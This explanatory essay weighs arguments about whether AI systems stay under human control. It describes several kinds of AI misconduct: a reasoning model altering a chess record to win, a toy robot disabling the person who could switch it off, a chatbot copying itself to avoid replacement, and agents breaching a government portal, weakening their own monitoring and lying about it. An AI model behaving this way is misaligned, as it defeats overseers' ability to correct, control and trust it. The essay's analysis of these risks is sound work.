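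But the checkers program doesn't support Wiener as well as he thought. Samuel could not control which moves it found, but he could still change its rules or switch it off, so a program can outplay its maker and still be under his control.

Wiener's point about time is much better, and it applies even to machines that aren't intelligent. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software that accidentally set off old code. The code sent millions of orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The computers had no will and followed their instructions exactly. The staff could have switched them off, but they did not know what was wrong.

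Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later. Commenting on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, he called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for man's failings. He preferred Wiener's 1952 statement that the machine's dangers are merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

Wiener might have agreed with some of this, since he told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men thought that people would be to blame if a machine did harm. That does not settle whether people would notice their mistake in time, which the two men disagreed about.

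### Winning by the letter

Wiener gave a less dramatic example than nuclear war. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity, he wrote, may make so many unsellable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose the factory can make 100,000 bottles a day at a cost of 10 cents each, but customers buy only 60,000. If the objective is the number of bottles made, running at full capacity scores 100,000 a day, while matching demand scores only 60,000. After 180 days of perfect scores, the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles, which cost $720,000 to make. Nothing has malfunctioned, so Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not apply.

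Engineers call it specification gaming when a system meets its objective literally but defeats the purpose. This happens often with systems that learn, because training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour the designers never thought of. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives two older examples. One agent was supposed to water tomatoes, but its score depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick, so it stood that brick on end instead of stacking it.

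More capable models do this too. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win a game against a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes altered the record of the position to give itself a winning one, though no one had suggested this. In one game it reasoned that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. Claude's shortcut for adding up lists was also specification gaming.

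In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories about disasters of this sort are self-refuting because they require an AI so brilliant that it can rewire brains, yet so stupid that it misunderstands a simple request. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

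This is a good answer to the old image of a computer that takes every word literally, since current chatbots are very good at working out what people mean. But o1-preview doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything, since it distinguished winning from winning fairly. Pinker himself argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If so, a machine may understand what its makers want and still act on something else, such as whatever raised its score in training.

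A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible objective, which engineers call goal misgeneralization. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Later, in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its designers had rewarded the right thing, but in training, pursuing keys had scored just as well as pursuing chests.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

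These examples concern a machine's goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes a separate argument about what a machine might do while pursuing almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains why. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has similar reasons to get more resources, improve its program, copy itself and stop people from changing its goal.

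The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 in an idea now known as instrumental convergence. He argued that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims would help with a wide range of final goals. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to turn itself off, but Omohundro thinks few useful systems have goals like that.

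The computer scientist Stuart Russell often makes the point with a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 public exchange in which he defended it. In his toy model, the robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person.

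If the reward is 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off first, the robot's average reward is:

leaving the person alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

disabling the person: 1 × 1 = 1

A program that picks the higher number will press the button, even though the difference is tiny, because nothing in the calculation counts against pressing it. The program doesn't have to fear death, enjoy power or be alive to do this, just as a satnav doesn't have to dislike traffic to choose an empty road.

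In his reply to Wiener, Samuel had accepted that a machine could have subsidiary intentions, which it derives from the programmer's own by rules the programmer wrote. Disabling the person is such an intention. The robot derives it correctly from the goal of fetching coffee, but the programmer would be horrified by it.

### Do such drives have to evolve?

Critics reply that people are projecting human motives onto machines. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, started the 2019 debate with the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that stayed alive, and no AI system has evolved that way. Even among intelligent animals, the drive to dominate varies. Female Asian elephants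 live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight. Pinker similarly argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as defeating rivals only because it evolved through competition.

They are probably right that intelligence alone will not give a machine such an instinct. But Russell's robot presses the button because of its coffee goal, not an instinct for survival, so the lack of that instinct does not weaken Russell's argument.

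LeCun understood this and had other answers. In the 2019 debate he made five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on.
2. Only very stupid designers would leave safeguards out of the objective.
3. Competent designers would also make sure that they could add safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialized machines beat general ones.

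The first is correct about a single cup of coffee, but a bottle factory's goal has no natural end. The second works in the toy model. If the objective subtracts 10 points for disabling a person, pressing the button scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot leaves the person alone. But it could lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, which scores 1 unless the designer thought to penalize it. Richard Mallah said in the debate that there are too many such caveats to write them all down.

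LeCun's third answer depends on people noticing the problem in time, as Wiener had said. LeCun cited Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier because the results were bad. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since intelligent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and run it for years. One could equally say that the example proved LeCun's point, since Facebook did change the objective.

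Zador objected that disabling people would be a poor strategy for most robots, because other people would retaliate. He suggested that a robot could instead protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can get machines' goals right and how sure they need to be. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not when human survival was at risk. A toy model cannot show how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given what we know about the goals a machine might have, and TurnTrout complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides should have been discussing that likelihood.

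The argument from evolution may also stop holding if AI systems begin to evolve. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry, who thinks that AI wants "nothing much", was answering a paper by biologists and AI researchers about such systems. If AI systems copied themselves with variations and people could not control which copies survived, selection would favour those that survived best, as it favoured parasites among Thomas Ray's self-copying programs. That would undermine Zador and LeCun's reassurance, but only for systems that reproduce in this way.

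### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

A better objection to Omohundro's argument is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly notes in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that someone you ask for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world.

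That is because people have many goals, and most of them limit one another. Language models may have acquired something similar from human writing. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model doesn't treat a stated goal as the only thing that counts, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it ran a laboratory, because a model can give the right answer to a question without acting on it.

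Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses the argument mathematically and finds some truth in it. He finds that if an agent always picks whatever best serves its goals, and we know nothing about those goals, power tends to be useful to it. But often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a faster computer is more useful to a chess player, and a bigger workshop to a carpenter. Tarsney concludes that the argument is less useful for prediction than people have hoped, except for agents with a good chance of gaining almost total power.

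Experiments have not settled the question. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* quotes Bengio as saying that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that a new version would replace it. Quanta Magazine found in the transcripts of such a test that the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost", said that nothing else mattered, and shown it a company email explaining how it could copy itself.

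The test is therefore poor evidence that chatbots want to live. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it had to keep going by its own efforts. He may be right, but the chatbot acted to stay in operation even though its instructions concerned renewable energy. That behavior is a problem for step 3 whether or not the chatbot cared, because people do give machines badly worded orders.

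### Agents in use

Since then, companies have given AI agents real work and access to real computer systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one of the June cases, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

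ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems OpenAI used to watch them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation, but that the agents might just have been too persistent in their tasks. Persistence would be enough for Omohundro's argument, which requires only that a machine remove whatever gets in the way of its task.

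The nineteen cases show that step 3 is false, because OpenAI made these agents and did not want any of this to happen. We can't infer from them how often agents misbehave, because the agents do an enormous number of tasks and OpenAI may not have found every case.

One possible cause is that training rewards high scores, and scoring well is not quite the same as doing what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They led each version to believe that its users or developers wanted one thing while its grader rewarded another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, which might have changed the result, so the study is evidence about what such training has to overcome, not about how released models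 behave.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed in a review published in October, but said the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or successful training. METR also described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

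METR thinks the risk is low mainly because of what machines cannot yet do, whereas the popular reason is that machines follow their programs. If METR is right, machines will become less safe as they improve, unless people also get better at controlling them. The popular reason implies that a much more capable machine would be just as safe, since it would follow its program too.

A machine can follow its program without doing what the program's author wants, or the reverse. The endless search follows its instructions perfectly and is no use to its author. If a hardware fault stopped it, the machine would do what its author wanted by failing to follow its program. So even if step 1 is true of every computer ever built, it does not show that any of them will stay under control.
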